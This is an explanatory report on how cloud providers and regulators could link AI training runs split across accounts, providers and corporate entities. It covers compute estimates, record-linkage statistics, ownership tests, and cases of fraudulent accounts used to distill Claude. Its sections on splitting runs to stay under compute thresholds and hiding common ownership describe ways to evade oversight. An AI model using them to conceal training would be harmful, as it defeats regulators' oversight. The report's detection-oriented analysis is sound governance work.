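# Linking AI training jobs spread across cloud accounts, regions and providers

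## What does it mean to link training jobs, and why are they spread out?

Companies that build large AI models rent much of their computing power, often from several suppliers. The work for one model can therefore be spread across many customer accounts, several countries and competing cloud providers. Linking means concluding from evidence that separate accounts or jobs belong to one customer or to one training run. A training run is the computation that produces one AI model, however many machines, accounts or sites it uses. Cloud companies had reasons to link accounts before anyone regulated AI, since a customer they have banned may return under a new name. Regulators have a newer reason, which is that some laws attach duties to training runs above a compute threshold (a set amount of computing, such as 10^26 arithmetic operations). An official who sees only parts of a run cannot tell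 whether the whole run has crossed that threshold.

### How providers sell computing power

A provider is a company that rents out computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the largest, and smaller specialists include Lambda and Nscale. For AI training, they rent time on GPUs, chips that perform many multiplications and additions at once, or on comparable chips of their own design. Nvidia's H100 is a GPU often used as a standard for comparison. A server usually holds eight H100s, and fast cabling joins servers into a cluster so that a single job can run across them.

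The basic unit of sale is the chip-hour. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud companies could do for regulators, distinguishes on-demand rental, which providers bill by the second or the hour, from reservations that last days or months. Chips are scarce enough that a customer who wants thousands of them has to ask in advance (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*), and an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually means talks with a sales team. The biggest buyers commit to spending for years. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, by the newsletter writer Sean (2026), reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

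A cloud provider uses accounts to bill customers and manage their logins. One customer may hold many accounts, for instance one per team, to keep costs separate and prevent a mistake in one account from damaging the others. The machines are in regions, which are groups of data centers in one geographic area, and an account can normally rent machines in more than one region. A customer may also rent through a reseller, a company that rents computing power from a provider and sells it on. The provider then bills the reseller and may not know who the final user is. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to look into such subleases where they matter.

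Cloud providers already record information such as the hardware a customer requests, how long it runs, the traffic in and out of the cluster and the energy it consumes, according to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026). They do not collect the customer's code and data, because that would breach confidentiality. Anyone trying to link two jobs therefore works mostly with bills, identities and measurements, and seldom with the model itself.

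### Counting the operations in a training run

An operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, and the total number of operations measures how much computing a training run used. That total can be calculated from either the model or the hardware.

The calculation from the model needs two quantities. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, which training sets. Tokens are the fragments of text, typically a little shorter than a word, on which the model trains. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. That is two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, so four more. This gives the usual rule for models of the current type, which Seferis and Fist also use:

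operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take as a running example a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, and about 41 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (4.1 × 10^13) ≈ 9.96 × 10^25, or about 10^26 operations

The calculation from the hardware starts with the speed of the chip. At the 16-bit precision common in training, an H100 can in theory perform about 989 trillion operations per second. Real jobs fall well short of that, because chips wait for data and for each other, and 40% utilisation is a reasonable assumption. Seferis and Fist give about 100 days as the typical length of a frontier run, which is 8.64 million seconds. One chip then contributes

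(989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.42 × 10^21 operations

and 10^26 divided by that figure is roughly 29,000 chips. Heim and colleagues give a much higher number for the same total, around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Their own inputs, at the chip speed used here, yield about 38,000, so their figure looks too high.

A provider does not normally know how many parameters a customer's model has or how many tokens it was trained on, so it has to estimate compute from the number of chips rented and the hours they were used. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. They distinguish a theoretical estimate, which multiplies peak speed by rental time and an assumed utilisation, from an empirical one, which draws on measurements such as how busy the chips actually were. Both methods estimate the customer's total compute, which may have gone to one large training run,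 several small ones, or answering paying users' questions. Heim and colleagues treat this total as an upper bound on any single job, which is correct as long as the job stays with that customer at that provider. The bound fails if a run extends to other customers or providers, because the run can then be several times larger than any total the provider has recorded.

### Dividing the run in sequence or in parallel

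If five buyers, or one buyer using five providers, split the running example equally, each part comes to 2 × 10^25 operations. The way the developer has divided the work determines what each provider sees.

In a sequential division, one part of a training run continues from another part's checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. For example, a developer might train a model on one provider's machines for a while, then copy the checkpoint to a second provider and resume training there. Seferis and Fist consider this the simplest and most economical way to split a run, because it changes the logistics but hardly affects the technical work.

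In a parallel division, all the parts train at the same time. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the sites periodically combine their results in a step called synchronisation. Engineers also use this technique, known as data parallelism, inside every large cluster, where the copies normally synchronise after each training step over very fast links. Synchronising that often is difficult over long distances. Low-communication training, a family of methods that includes DiLoCo, synchronises the sites only rarely, which makes ordinary long-distance connections more usable.

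| | Whole run in one place | Each of five parts, in parallel | Each of five parts, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 29,000 | 5,800 | 29,000 |
| Days | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Chip-hours | 70 million | 14 million | 14 million |
| Operations | 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |

The figures in the last column apply only if every provider in the sequence can supply the full 29,000 chips. If each can supply only 5,800, the sequence takes 500 days, which is still within the roughly 18 months that Seferis and Fist treat as the longest a developer would accept.

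Sequential and parallel divisions leave different traces. A full-size sequential part is short but intense: 29,000 chips perform about 10^24 operations a day, and a provider can notice that this rate would reach 10^26 in 100 days. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate a customer's rate as well as the running total. A parallel part runs at a fifth of that rate and looks like a mid-sized job, but it has to exchange data with machines elsewhere throughout its run. A developer can also mix the two. In either case, each part is a substantial purchase. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, its 14 million chip-hours cost $28 million, and Egan and Heim say that kind of order goes through a sales team.

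### Same customer, same project, same training run

Much confusion about linking comes from treating three questions as one. If two cloud accounts are billed to the same bank account, the provider has good evidence that they belong to the same customer, which is a matter of identity and ownership. But the accounts may serve different projects, such as the company's payroll and its AI research.

Accounts can also belong to the same project without sharing a training run. A team building the next version of a chatbot may do dozens of runs, because it will train small trial models before the large one, abandon some attempts and start again, and perhaps train a cheaper companion model. Two accounts share a run only if the computation in both went into the parameters of the same model, either through a checkpoint passed from one to the other or through synchronisation.

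The difference between linking accounts and linking jobs matters when an analyst adds up compute. Suppose a company trains two unrelated models in two accounts, using 6 × 10^25 operations for each. An analyst who correctly establishes common ownership, but then adds the totals as if there were one run, gets 1.2 × 10^26 and wrongly reports that the run crossed the 10^26 line. The error is a false link between the jobs, which is a conclusion that two unrelated accounts or jobs belong together.

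Parts of the same training run can belong to different customers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes INTELLECT-1, a model trained on machines that many separate parties contributed in different places. A search that begins with ownership records would miss such a case, while one that begins with data traffic might find it. The paper reserves the word "decentralised" for training of this sort, without a central coordinator, and uses "distributed" when a single organisation directs work across distant sites.

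### Why lawful buyers spread their work

AI developers mostly spread their work across providers for reasons unrelated to regulation. Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it had to describe its suppliers to investors before it listed its shares in November 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) identifies four large suppliers in the October prospectus: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, whose deals are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic explained in the prospectus that computing power is scarce, that the market for it is "intensely competitive", and that the big cloud companies develop AI of their own and might put their own needs first. Anthropic has also built software that assigns work to different chips at different providers, which lowers its costs and its dependence on any one of them.

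Training is also spread out because companies buy compute in a hurry. According to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, demand for Anthropic's coding and office products surprised the company in 2026, and it rushed to sign with any provider that could deliver. By the time of the listing, the analyst Nick Patience counted roughly $895 billion of commitments in the amended filing, some of them with smaller firms. Two of these looked shaky. Lambda had missed a lease deadline, which gave Anthropic the right to end a $34.9 billion contract, and up to $44.6 billion with Nscale depended on financing that nobody had yet found.

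Like Anthropic, OpenAI buys computing capacity from competing suppliers, and it had at least four at the start of 2026. In November 2025 it announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon, on top of the capacity it already rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

These contracts are not evidence that single training runs already extend across competing providers. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and that this lets it match each workload to the chip that suits it best. That describes different jobs in different places. In the terms set out above, the jobs share a customer and will often share a project, but Anthropic did not say whether any one run has spanned two providers.

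The evidence is firmer for training spread across data centers that a single company controls. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google each combined several data centers, to train GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 respectively, but the companies have not disclosed how far apart the sites were. The main reason for spreading training out is the need for electricity. The largest runs in mid-2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, and forecasts for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more. Few sites can get that much power, so a developer that cannot build one very large data center may use several smaller ones.

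Jobs are also spread out for more ordinary reasons. Providers keep data centers in many countries so that a local failure does not stop everything and users get quick responses. Some data is not allowed to leave the country where its owner holds it, so the computing has to happen there. Groups of companies buy computing through subsidiaries because each has its own budget, or because a company they acquired already had a cloud contract. If a supplier stops delivering in the middle of a run, the obvious remedy is to move the latest checkpoint to another supplier, which looks the same in the records as deliberately splitting the run into sequential parts.

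### Structuring, a term from banking law

Structuring means dividing an activity into parts so that each stays below a reporting threshold. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers split their deposits across accounts or days to avoid a report. US law makes this a crime in itself. Several small deposits count as structuring only if the customer's purpose was to avoid the report. Purpose matters in computing too. A developer may split one run across five providers because no single provider had enough chips, so proof that the parts belong together does not show why the developer divided them.

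Egan and Heim applied the banking comparison to AI in October 2023, when they proposed that the US government require providers to verify the identity of their largest customers, as banks do. By their account, regulators hardly enforced the reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and banks hardly complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, reports rose sharply and customers became more evasive, splitting their transactions more often to stay under the reporting threshold. If compute customers respond the same way, finding few cases of splitting while a compute threshold is new would be little reassurance.

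Egan and Heim expected developers to respond to a compute threshold by breaking a large project into smaller ones, but some of their safeguards work better when a customer doesn't split its project. They thought that nearly all users would fall either far below the threshold or well above it, and suggested warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of it. In the running example, each provider sees only 20% of a 10^26 threshold, so neither warning would trigger. Egan and Heim recognised this gap and proposed that providers share information to close it, but warned that US competition law might be an obstacle.

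Heim and colleagues examined the problem in a March 2024 paper. Part of it is now out of date because they built it around a US executive order that the next administration revoked in January 2025, but one of its distinctions still holds. A single provider can fairly easily find a run divided among its own data centers because it holds all the records, whereas several providers would have to combine theirs. Heim and colleagues were also fairly optimistic that developers would struggle to stay under a computing threshold by splitting a run among providers. They reasoned that a new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold were just above current models, a developer would therefore need more than ten providers to keep every part below it, and there were hardly that many with enough capacity.

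This argument depends on the size of the run, and it works for a model of 10^27 operations when the threshold is 10^26. If a run only just reaches the threshold, as in the running example, splitting it in two would be enough to keep each part below it, and splitting it in five leaves a wide margin. Supply has also changed. Anthropic's filings alone list at least six sellers, including SpaceX, and 5,800 chips is a small order by 2026 standards. In April, Anthropic put its own use of Trainium2 chips, which are a different product, at more than a million.

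In 2023 and 2024, it was natural to think of structuring as mainly sequential, because parallel training between distant sites seemed impractical at large scale. Kryś and colleagues argued in July 2025 that low-communication methods had made parallel structuring considerably more feasible, and that work on identity checks and monitoring was not keeping up. They were unsure how likely anyone was to try parallel structuring.

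## Can payment and identity records show that several accounts have one owner?

Payment and identity records can usually show that several accounts at one provider have the same owner, and often the customer has already declared them as a group. Linking undeclared accounts is harder, because the provider has to estimate how likely they are to have the same owner from overlapping details, such as a bank account or a login address. Unrelated customers can share these details too, most obviously when they buy through the same reseller.

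### What a provider knows about an account

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, uses the term "account information" in its *Data Privacy FAQs* for what customers supply when they open or manage an account, such as names, usernames, phone numbers, email addresses and billing information. Its *Privacy Notice* (2025) mentions cookies and other identifiers that let AWS recognise a customer's browser or device. As customers use the service, a provider can log the network address of each login and each use of an access key, a secret code that a customer's software uses to identify itself. It also stores the permissions that let one account read another's files.

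| Item two accounts share | How strongly it suggests one owner | How unrelated accounts come to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax number | Very strongly | A reseller enters its own number for its clients |
| Bank account | Strongly | A reseller or an accounting firm pays for several clients |
| Payment card | Strongly | The same, or someone has stolen the card |
| Contract signatory | Fairly strongly | An agent or lawyer signs for several companies |
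| Email domain | Strongly if a company owns the domain, hardly at all for a public email service | An IT contractor registers accounts for its clients |
| Billing name and address | Moderately | Many firms use one office building or registration agent |
| Phone number | Moderately | A switchboard, a contractor or a filler value |
| Device | Moderately | A consultant manages several clients from one laptop |
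| Login address | Weakly | Staff of many firms connect through one network service |
| Access key | Strongly for common control | A contractor's software holds the key, or a thief does |
| Storage permission | Strongly for cooperation, weakly for ownership | A company opens its files to a supplier or research partner |

These gradings are judgements, and they assume that the provider has verified the customer's details. An unverified name shows only what somebody entered in a form. Even a verified tax number identifies only one legal entity, and a corporate group may include dozens of them.

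The tags customers put on machines may reveal more about a project than billing details do. AWS's *Tenet 3. Have a clear strategy and governance to support it*, which advises companies that use several clouds, recommends tagging every machine and data store with its owner and purpose. A customer that follows this advice may put the same project name on machines in several accounts. AWS's FAQs exclude tags from "customer content", so the terms that protect that content do not clearly cover them. But the FAQs also advise customers to keep confidential details out of tags, and customers can write whatever they like in them.

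### Links that customers declare themselves

Large customers hold many accounts partly because providers advise them to. AWS recommends separate accounts for different business units, and further divisions between development, testing and live services.

Customers can join their AWS accounts using AWS Organizations. According to the AWS billing guide, one account becomes the management account and pays the charges of all the member accounts. The members still receive bills, but only for information. This is the easy case for a provider that wants to add up a customer's computing, because the customer has stated which accounts belong together.

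Customers also save money by telling the provider that their accounts belong together. AWS treats all accounts in an organization as one for billing. *Effective billing date, account activity, and volume discounts* gives the example of Bob, who transfers 8 terabytes of data in a month, and Susan, who transfers 4. Because Bob's account pays for both, AWS prices the data as 12 terabytes, and the price per terabyte is lower at larger volumes. The accounts also share discounts on machines reserved in advance, which matters to anyone spending tens of millions of dollars on GPUs.

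Customers choose whether to group their accounts, though. On a support page, AWS advises customers who get a separate invoice for each account they own to set up an organization. Even a declared group may not look like one customer from its bills, because AWS sells through several legal entities, and an organization whose accounts buy from more than one of them receives a bill from each.

Accounts can also share a payer without sharing an owner. AWS's *Understanding Consolidated Bills* describes "billing transfer", in which an outside account takes over the bills of several organizations. AWS still calculates charges and discounts for each organization separately. An analyst who looked only at who pays would count all of these organizations as one customer.

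A company also does not always know which accounts it has. AWS warns of "shadow IT", meaning provider accounts that staff open without approval, and suggests that companies search their expense reports and network traffic for them. A developer could therefore unknowingly leave accounts out of a list it gives a regulator.

### From exact matching to probabilities

For accounts outside any declared group, the provider has to work out which records refer to the same person or organisation, a problem statisticians call record linkage. The simplest method is exact matching. The provider converts all values to a common format, so that two ways of writing a phone number come out the same, and then lists every pair of accounts that share a value such as a tax number or bank account.

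Exact matching misses true links when someone mistypes a number or changes banks, and it creates false links when unrelated people's records contain the same placeholder value. The UK Ministry of Justice (2026) links records of individual people across several justice databases every week, and it checks each new dataset for placeholder dates of birth and "unknown" postcodes to avoid such false links. A cloud provider would have to do the same with phone numbers made up of zeros. Exact matching also can't weigh one match against another, or against a field that differs.

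The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard solution in 1969. Their method, which *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) describes as the most widely used in the field, needs two probabilities for each field that the analyst compares. The notation here follows Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the Ministry of Justice's free linkage software:

- m is the chance that the field agrees if the two accounts have the same owner.
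- u is the chance that the field agrees if they have different owners.

Errors in the data lower m, and so do legitimate differences, such as a company paying from two bank accounts. The other probability, u, measures coincidence. In Splink's examples about people, two strangers have the same sex about half the time but share a surname less than 1% of the time, so a matching surname is far better evidence. The weight of a field is

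log2(m/u) if the field agrees, and log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)) if it differs.

Each point of weight doubles the odds that the accounts have one owner, and each negative point halves them. The analyst adds the weights of all the fields to a starting value, which represents the prior odds that two accounts picked at random have one owner. Almost all random pairs have different owners, so the starting value is far below zero and greatly affects the total.

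Suppose a provider has 2,000 accounts that rent GPUs in bulk. Half belong to companies with a single account, and half to 200 companies with five accounts each. The 2,000 accounts form 1,999,000 possible pairs. Each of the 200 companies owns ten of these pairs, so 2,000 pairs have one owner, and the prior odds that a randomly chosen pair does are about 1 to 1,000. The provider then compares two accounts that pay from the same bank account and log in from the same network address but have different email domains. The values of m and u are invented for illustration.

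| Evidence | Chance if same owner | Chance if different owners | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds, about 1 to 1,000 | | | −9.96 |
| Same bank account | 0.5 | 0.0005 | +9.97 |
| Same login address | 0.4 | 0.01 | +5.32 |
| Different email domain | 0.2 | 0.998 | −2.32 |
| Total | | | +3.01 |

The total converts to a probability as follows:

probability = 2^3.01 / (1 + 2^3.01) ≈ 8 / 9 ≈ 0.89

So there is an 89% chance that the two accounts have one owner. The shared bank account alone would have given only about 50%. Of the 2,000 pairs with one owner, half pay from the same bank account, which makes 1,000 pairs. But 0.05% of the almost two million unrelated pairs also share a bank account, which makes about 1,000 more. A single reseller that pays for 45 clients can produce nearly all of these unrelated matches, since 45 accounts form 990 pairs. If the provider recognises the reseller's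 bank account and leaves it out of the comparison, hardly any coincidences remain, and a shared bank account becomes very strong evidence.

### Where the calculation can mislead

A provider can estimate u from random pairs of accounts, nearly all of which have different owners. It can estimate m from the groups of accounts that customers have declared, by counting how often accounts in the same group share a bank account or an email domain. But these customers have no reason to hide the connection. An owner who wants accounts to look unrelated will supply different details on purpose, so differences are weaker evidence of separate owners than the formula assumes. In the example, the different email domains lower the probability of a single owner from 98% to 89%, and most of that reduction is unjustified if the owner might be hiding the connection.

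Adding the weights also assumes that the fields are independent, given whether the accounts have the same owner. Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* warns against highly correlated fields such as city and postcode, and billing records contain many such fields. Suppose the two accounts in the example also share a billing address, with m = 0.7 and u = 0.001 for this field. The formula adds 9.45 points, which raises the probability above 99.9%. But a reseller that pays for two clients has probably entered its own address for both. In that case the address adds almost no evidence beyond the shared bank account, so its weight should be close to zero.

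The provider still has to decide what to do with the probability. Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds. Pairs above the upper one count as links, pairs below the lower one count as non-links, and a person reviews the rest. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016), this rule sends the fewest possible pairs to review for given error rates. The error rates still have to be chosen, and *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) calls setting thresholds subjective. A stricter threshold gives fewer false links but misses more true ones, so the Ministry of Justice publishes its links at three thresholds and lets users pick. Its tables are for statistical analysis, and it notes that operational uses usually need stricter thresholds and more manual review.

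An accuracy of 89% is enough for a cloud provider to question a customer, but it is a poor basis for telling a regulator that the customer has crossed a compute threshold, because about one in nine such reports would name the wrong owner.

### How one shared card can join strangers

A training run may use five accounts or fifty, so the provider has to combine linked pairs into groups. The usual method, which the Ministry of Justice also uses, is to put all accounts connected by a chain of links into one cluster. If account A shares a bank account with B, and B shares a phone number with C, all three are in the same cluster, even if A and C share no details. This helps when an owner has given different details at different times, but a single false link can merge two large clusters that were each correct.

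If each of the reseller's 45 clients has used 3 × 10^24 operations, together they have used 1.35 × 10^26. A provider that took the shared bank account as proof of common ownership would report one customer above the 10^26 threshold, although each client had used only 3% of the threshold. If one client also had its office in the same building as a large AI developer, and the provider accepted the address as a link, it would add the developer's accounts to the cluster too.

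Research on Bitcoin has measured how quickly such errors accumulate. A Bitcoin user can hold any number of addresses, and investigators try to group them by owner. One clue is the change from a payment. A payer often has to spend more than the price, as with a banknote in a shop, and their software sends the remainder to a new address they control. Anyone who can tell the change from the payment can link the new address to the payer. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) describes a machine-learning classifier that identifies the change. The researchers accepted only predictions that the classifier rated at least 99% likely, which corresponded to a false-positive rate of 0.044% in their tests.

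Even so, clusters for separate services merged. The researchers had labels for 273 services, such as exchanges and gambling sites, and 113 of them ended up in a single cluster of 223.9 million addresses.

The researchers solved most of the problem by using evidence against links. If the classifier was confident that a transfer was a payment to someone else, they blocked the payer's cluster from merging with the recipient's. This rule prevented 413,608 merges, and they then found only seven cases in which two of the labelled services had merged. The result depended on a strict threshold, as there were 12 such cases at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 60 at 1%.

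A cloud provider has similar evidence. It may have verified that two accounts have different owners, or know that one customer is a reseller and another is its client. The lesson from Bitcoin is that such evidence should rule out merging the two accounts, because a long chain of weak links will otherwise join them.

The shape of a cluster can also suggest that some of its links are false. Splink's *Graph metrics* recommends looking for bridges, which are links whose removal would split a cluster in two. A bridge between two tightly connected groups is often a false link. Low density in a big cluster, meaning that only a small share of all possible links are present, is also a reason for suspicion. According to Splink, such measures are rarely conclusive by themselves.

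Neither of these checks would catch the reseller. All 45 clients share one bank account, which links each client to every other. These 990 links give the cluster the highest possible density and no bridges, even though they all come from the same bank account. A provider therefore also has to count how many accounts use each card, address or phone number, and investigate any value that appears unusually often.

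### How Anthropic traced fraudulent accounts to AI laboratories

The closest published case involves accounts that queried a finished model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude, and Anthropic does not sell access in China.

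| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure indicators; timing fitted the company's public product plans |

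Anthropic said it was highly confident in all three attributions. It also listed matching network addresses and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Anthropic mentions shared payment methods only in its description of DeepSeek's campaign, by far the smallest. They helped to show that the accounts were working together, but did not reveal who was behind them. Anthropic identified those people from request metadata, the information that accompanies a request apart from its text, though it did not say which details it used.

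Anthropic competes with the three laboratories and described its evidence without publishing the underlying records. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the laboratories had responded publicly. Anthropic's claim that many accounts acted together is easier to accept than its attribution to particular laboratories, because it described a specific pattern in which variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

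Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers further campaigns up to August and attributes them to seven Chinese laboratories. The largest was Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July and a peak of nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 accounts. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used throwaway email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections through home internet addresses. Ordinary record linkage relies on these fields, but they carried much less information here. When Anthropic banned the first pool, the traffic quickly moved to the second.

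Attribution was harder because the laboratories mostly reached Claude through proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and sell access to them. In February, Anthropic described one such network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. In the Alibaba case, some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An analyst could have correctly linked those accounts to each other and still been wrong to attribute all their traffic to Alibaba. Some proxy services also used access keys stolen from legitimate companies, so those companies would appear in the records as part of the network.

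Anthropic says it now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts instead of banning them one at a time. When it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. Anthropic also reports that OpenAI has drawn attention to distillation of its models since early 2025, and that Google published an account of such attempts earlier in 2026.

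### What carries over to rented GPUs

A court case is closer to GPU rental, although the customer was mining cryptocurrency. *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, reports that Charles Parks obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two well-known cloud providers between January and August 2021 without paying for it. Parks registered numerous accounts under various names, companies and email addresses. When the providers asked about odd usage and unpaid bills, Parks put them off, and invented an online training company with 10,000 students to explain to one of them what the machines were for. Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

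Some of the email addresses used the domains of two companies that Parks ran, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC, so checking who owned those companies would have linked the accounts. The prosecutors did not say how investigators made the connection. The providers had noticed the unpaid bills and the unusual usage. A developer could avoid the first by paying on time, and heavy GPU use is normal for an AI company.

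GPU providers have much of the same kind of evidence that Anthropic used. They hold payment details and login addresses, and they can see when accounts start and stop machines. Each command that a customer sends to the provider's control system, for example to start a server, carries metadata about who sent it and from where. But GPU providers lack the content, whereas Anthropic could compare the prompts and see that they all targeted the same abilities. Anthropic also had a reason to act on every account, because each one broke its rules. Holding several cloud accounts is legitimate, so a provider has less reason to start investigating.

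A split training run is also likely to involve fewer and larger accounts than chatbot querying does. Anyone can open an account to query a chatbot, which is why the proxy services could replace banned accounts so easily, but large GPU orders go through a sales team. If the 29,000 chips of the running example were divided among 3,500 accounts, the number behind Alibaba's peak, each account would have about eight chips, or one server, and all those servers would need to exchange data with one another. A few large accounts, each with a contract, a signatory and a bank account, would give the provider much better records to compare and far fewer pairs that match by chance.

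Accurate records can still show different customers when the accounts have one owner. In its September report, Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to its parent. Anthropic inferred the connection partly because the service sold access to Anthropic and OpenAI models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. If two buyers are separate companies with their own bank accounts and staff, their payment records will correctly show two payers, so the provider has to find out who owns the companies.

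## When do separate companies count as one customer?

Whether separate companies count as one customer depends on which test a provider or regulator applies, and different tests can give very different totals for the same corporate group. Account records are not enough to decide this, because they describe only the company that signed the contract, which may be a subsidiary (a company that another company controls, usually by owning most of its shares).

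Newly formed companies give a provider even less to compare. They have no payment history and may not publish their first annual accounts until a year or more after they start buying. A joint venture, owned by two or more firms, may not clearly belong to any one group.

### One group and five buyers

Suppose the five buyers in the running example are separate companies that all rent from one provider. Each performs a fifth of the training run, or 2 × 10^25 operations, and a company called Lab directs the work. Each percentage in the diagram is the share of a company that the company above it owns.

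```
Parent
├── 100%  Lab
│         └── 60%  Lab Asia
├── 100%  Sister
└──  40%  Venture

Reseller (no owner in common with the others)
```

Several unrelated investors hold the other 60% of Venture, but a shareholder agreement lets Parent appoint most of the directors. Reseller sublets chips to Lab and to other clients.

| Company | What the provider sees in its own records |
|---|---|
| Parent | Nothing, since Parent has no account |
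| Lab | An AI developer that used 2 × 10^25 operations |
| Lab Asia | A foreign company with its own bank account, and perhaps Lab's email domain |
| Sister | A company with a different name, bank and address |
| Venture | A recently formed company with its own management |
| Reseller | A cloud business that used 6 × 10^25 operations for clients it has not named |

### Five tests and their totals

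| Test | Computing that counts as Lab's | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Same contracting party | Lab | 2 × 10^25 |
| Majority ownership | Lab and Lab Asia | 4 × 10^25 |
| Ultimate parent | The same, plus Sister | 6 × 10^25 |
| Effective control | The same, plus Venture | 8 × 10^25 |
| For the benefit of | The same, plus Lab's share of Reseller's account | 10^26 |

Billing systems use the first test. It needs no outside information, but the result depends on which company in the group happens to sign.

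The majority test adds companies in which Lab owns more than half the shares. The US Treasury has a similar rule for sanctions, treating a company as sanctioned if sanctioned parties together own at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly. Such a rule is easy to apply once the shareholdings are known, but it excludes a company in which Lab holds 49%. It also covers only companies below Lab in the ownership chain, so it misses Sister.

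To find each buyer's ultimate parent, an analyst traces its chain of majority owners up to a company that has none. The analyst then groups buyers with the same ultimate parent, which adds Sister. Venture has no majority owner, so it counts as a separate customer.

Effective control means the power to make a company's decisions, whether that power comes from shares, board seats or a contract. Venture now counts as part of the same customer, but the provider would need to read the shareholders' agreement to know that, and two lawyers might interpret the agreement differently. If another investor could block Venture's decisions, both investors' groups might report all of Venture's computing. A regulator who added their totals would then count the same operations twice.

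The "for the benefit of" test depends on who uses the result, regardless of ownership. It is the only one of the five tests under which the total reaches 10^26 operations, because it includes the part that Lab rented through Reseller. But the provider can't tell which of Reseller's operations were for Lab. If it counts Reseller's whole account, the total is 1.4 × 10^26, including 4 × 10^25 used by Reseller's other clients.

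The totals rise down the table only because all five companies contribute to one run. If Sister had trained a model of its own, its operations would still count toward the total under the ultimate-parent test but not under the benefit test. A provider would do best to use the ultimate parent to decide which accounts to examine together, and then look for technical evidence that their jobs belong to the same run.

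### What a provider can check

Company registers usually list a company's directors and registered address, and in some countries its shareholders and accounts. These records can be enough to trace a long chain of owners. For example, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) reports that Apex Enterprise Solutions, which began in Singapore in July 2023, has Cloud Intelligence (Cayman) Holding as its immediate parent and Alibaba Group Holding, the Chinese technology company, as its ultimate parent. Apex's registered address is also in a building that Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary Lazada lease.

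Apex's nationality is harder to determine. Alibaba Group Holding is a Cayman Islands company with contractual rights to the profits of Alibaba's Chinese business, so a test based on place of incorporation would assign Apex to Singapore or the Cayman Islands. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 avoids this problem by covering companies headquartered in China (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

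Beneficial-ownership registers name the people who ultimately own or control a company, typically anyone with a stake of about 25% or more. The United States has little of this information about its own companies. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury's financial crimes agency, FinCEN, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the country. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state must still report. The database was never public, and the law gives cloud providers no access to it.

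EU countries have such registers too, but the EU's Court of Justice ended general public access in November 2022. A 2024 directive grants access to people with a "legitimate interest", such as journalists, and gave member states until July 10, 2026 to put these access rules into national law. A business can qualify if it wants to check a planned deal for links to money laundering or terrorist financing. The directive does not list adding up a customer's computing as a purpose. Singapore also has a central register of controllers, but the public cannot search it.

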